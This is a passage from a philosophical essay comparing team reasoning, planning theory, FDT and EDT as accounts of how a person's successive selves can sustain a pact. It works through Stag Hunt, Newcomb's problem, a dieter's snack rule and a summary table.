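Since 20 is also the most an instance can get, every instance would earn 2.

The post's author thinks this requirement is too strict, because people sometimes make themselves worse off to punish others. The threat could be credible if the agent's identity were one of complete distrust in its future selves. The author uses "identity" to mean something like a self-model that each instance respects and expects the others to respect. Such an identity would work as a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that people can hold to without negotiating. A recovering alcoholic, for example, refuses a drink because being sober has become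 part of who she is, not because she has calculated the drink's effect on her later expectations.

One hope, still a conjecture, is that a shared identity could spare instances from working out what their successors believe, and what those successors believe about later ones. The simplest version of such an identity is an intention to repeat a fixed sequence of acts, much as people organize their lives around routines.

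An identity could make a pattern stable without making it good, since the distrustful rule is also a clear self-model. Instances that shared a procedure for comparing whole policies would do better, because they would find that earning 2 every day is worth 20. But all the instances have to use the procedure. A single instance that worked this out but knew its successors would follow the distrustful rule should still earn 1.

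### A procedure smaller than a person

Soares thinks a pact needs much less than a shared identity. In his notes to Carlsmith, he distinguishes a person from the procedure the person uses to decide. Suppose they play Stag Hunt, in which they catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can catch a hare alone. Each recognizes the game, does the same calculation and reaches the same conclusion. The calculation determines what both do, though neither controls the other.

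Now suppose each has to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if their pictures are identical. Their pictures will probably differ, because what they draw depends on memories, tastes and many other things they don't share. Similarly, a predictor could know that you will take one box in Newcomb's problem but have no idea what you would draw.

If this is right, the circle doesn't arise. Two strangers can use the same procedure without thinking of themselves as one agent, and so can Monday's self and Tuesday's self. But the procedure only links their choices, without making them care about the results. Jo's selves, for example, can use the same procedure while each values only her own day.

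People also don't always leave a decision to a small procedure. Soares admits that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem decides in a messy way that depends on her personality and on whatever arguments she has just heard. Because the choice depends on so much about her, fewer other people, or later selves, will make it in the same way. He says his own choice depends less on such details because he has already settled on a decision theory. He also thinks a sense of honour can lead people to pay the driver in the hitchhiker's case, even if they never reason about predictors.

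The dieter's pact can survive some interference of this kind. Suppose her calculation decides whether she eats the snack on 80% of later days, and her mood, which doesn't depend on what she does today, decides on the rest. That 80% is slightly too low to sustain the pact if she looks five days ahead, but much higher than she needs if she looks 30 days ahead. People therefore don't need to reason identically every day, as long as the calculation, rather than hunger or tiredness, determines what they do on some days.

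A simple rule such as "no snacks" makes this more likely, because she can apply it without consulting the rest of her mind. Her mood can still affect whether she applies it.

### What each account requires

Jo's original exam, in which each self gives her own day double weight, separates the accounts.

| Account | What the selves must have in common | When Jo's account gives her a reason to study |
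|---|---|---|
| Team reasoning | A view of themselves as one lasting person | When studying is best for Jo as a whole, even if today's self loses by it |
| Planning theory | A plan that the later self has good reason to trust | When she planned to study and her earlier judgment was more reliable |
| FDT | A decision procedure, which may be a small part of each mind | When the same procedure determines what she does on both days |
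| EDT | Only a correlation between their choices | When studying today makes it more than 50 percentage points likelier that she will study tomorrow |

The circularity objection is strongest against team reasoning, since a self who doesn't already identify with the whole person has no reason to do her part. Planning theory faces a milder version, because the later self must treat the earlier plan as her own. FDT and EDT avoid the objection only if the selves already care enough about what happens on each other's days.
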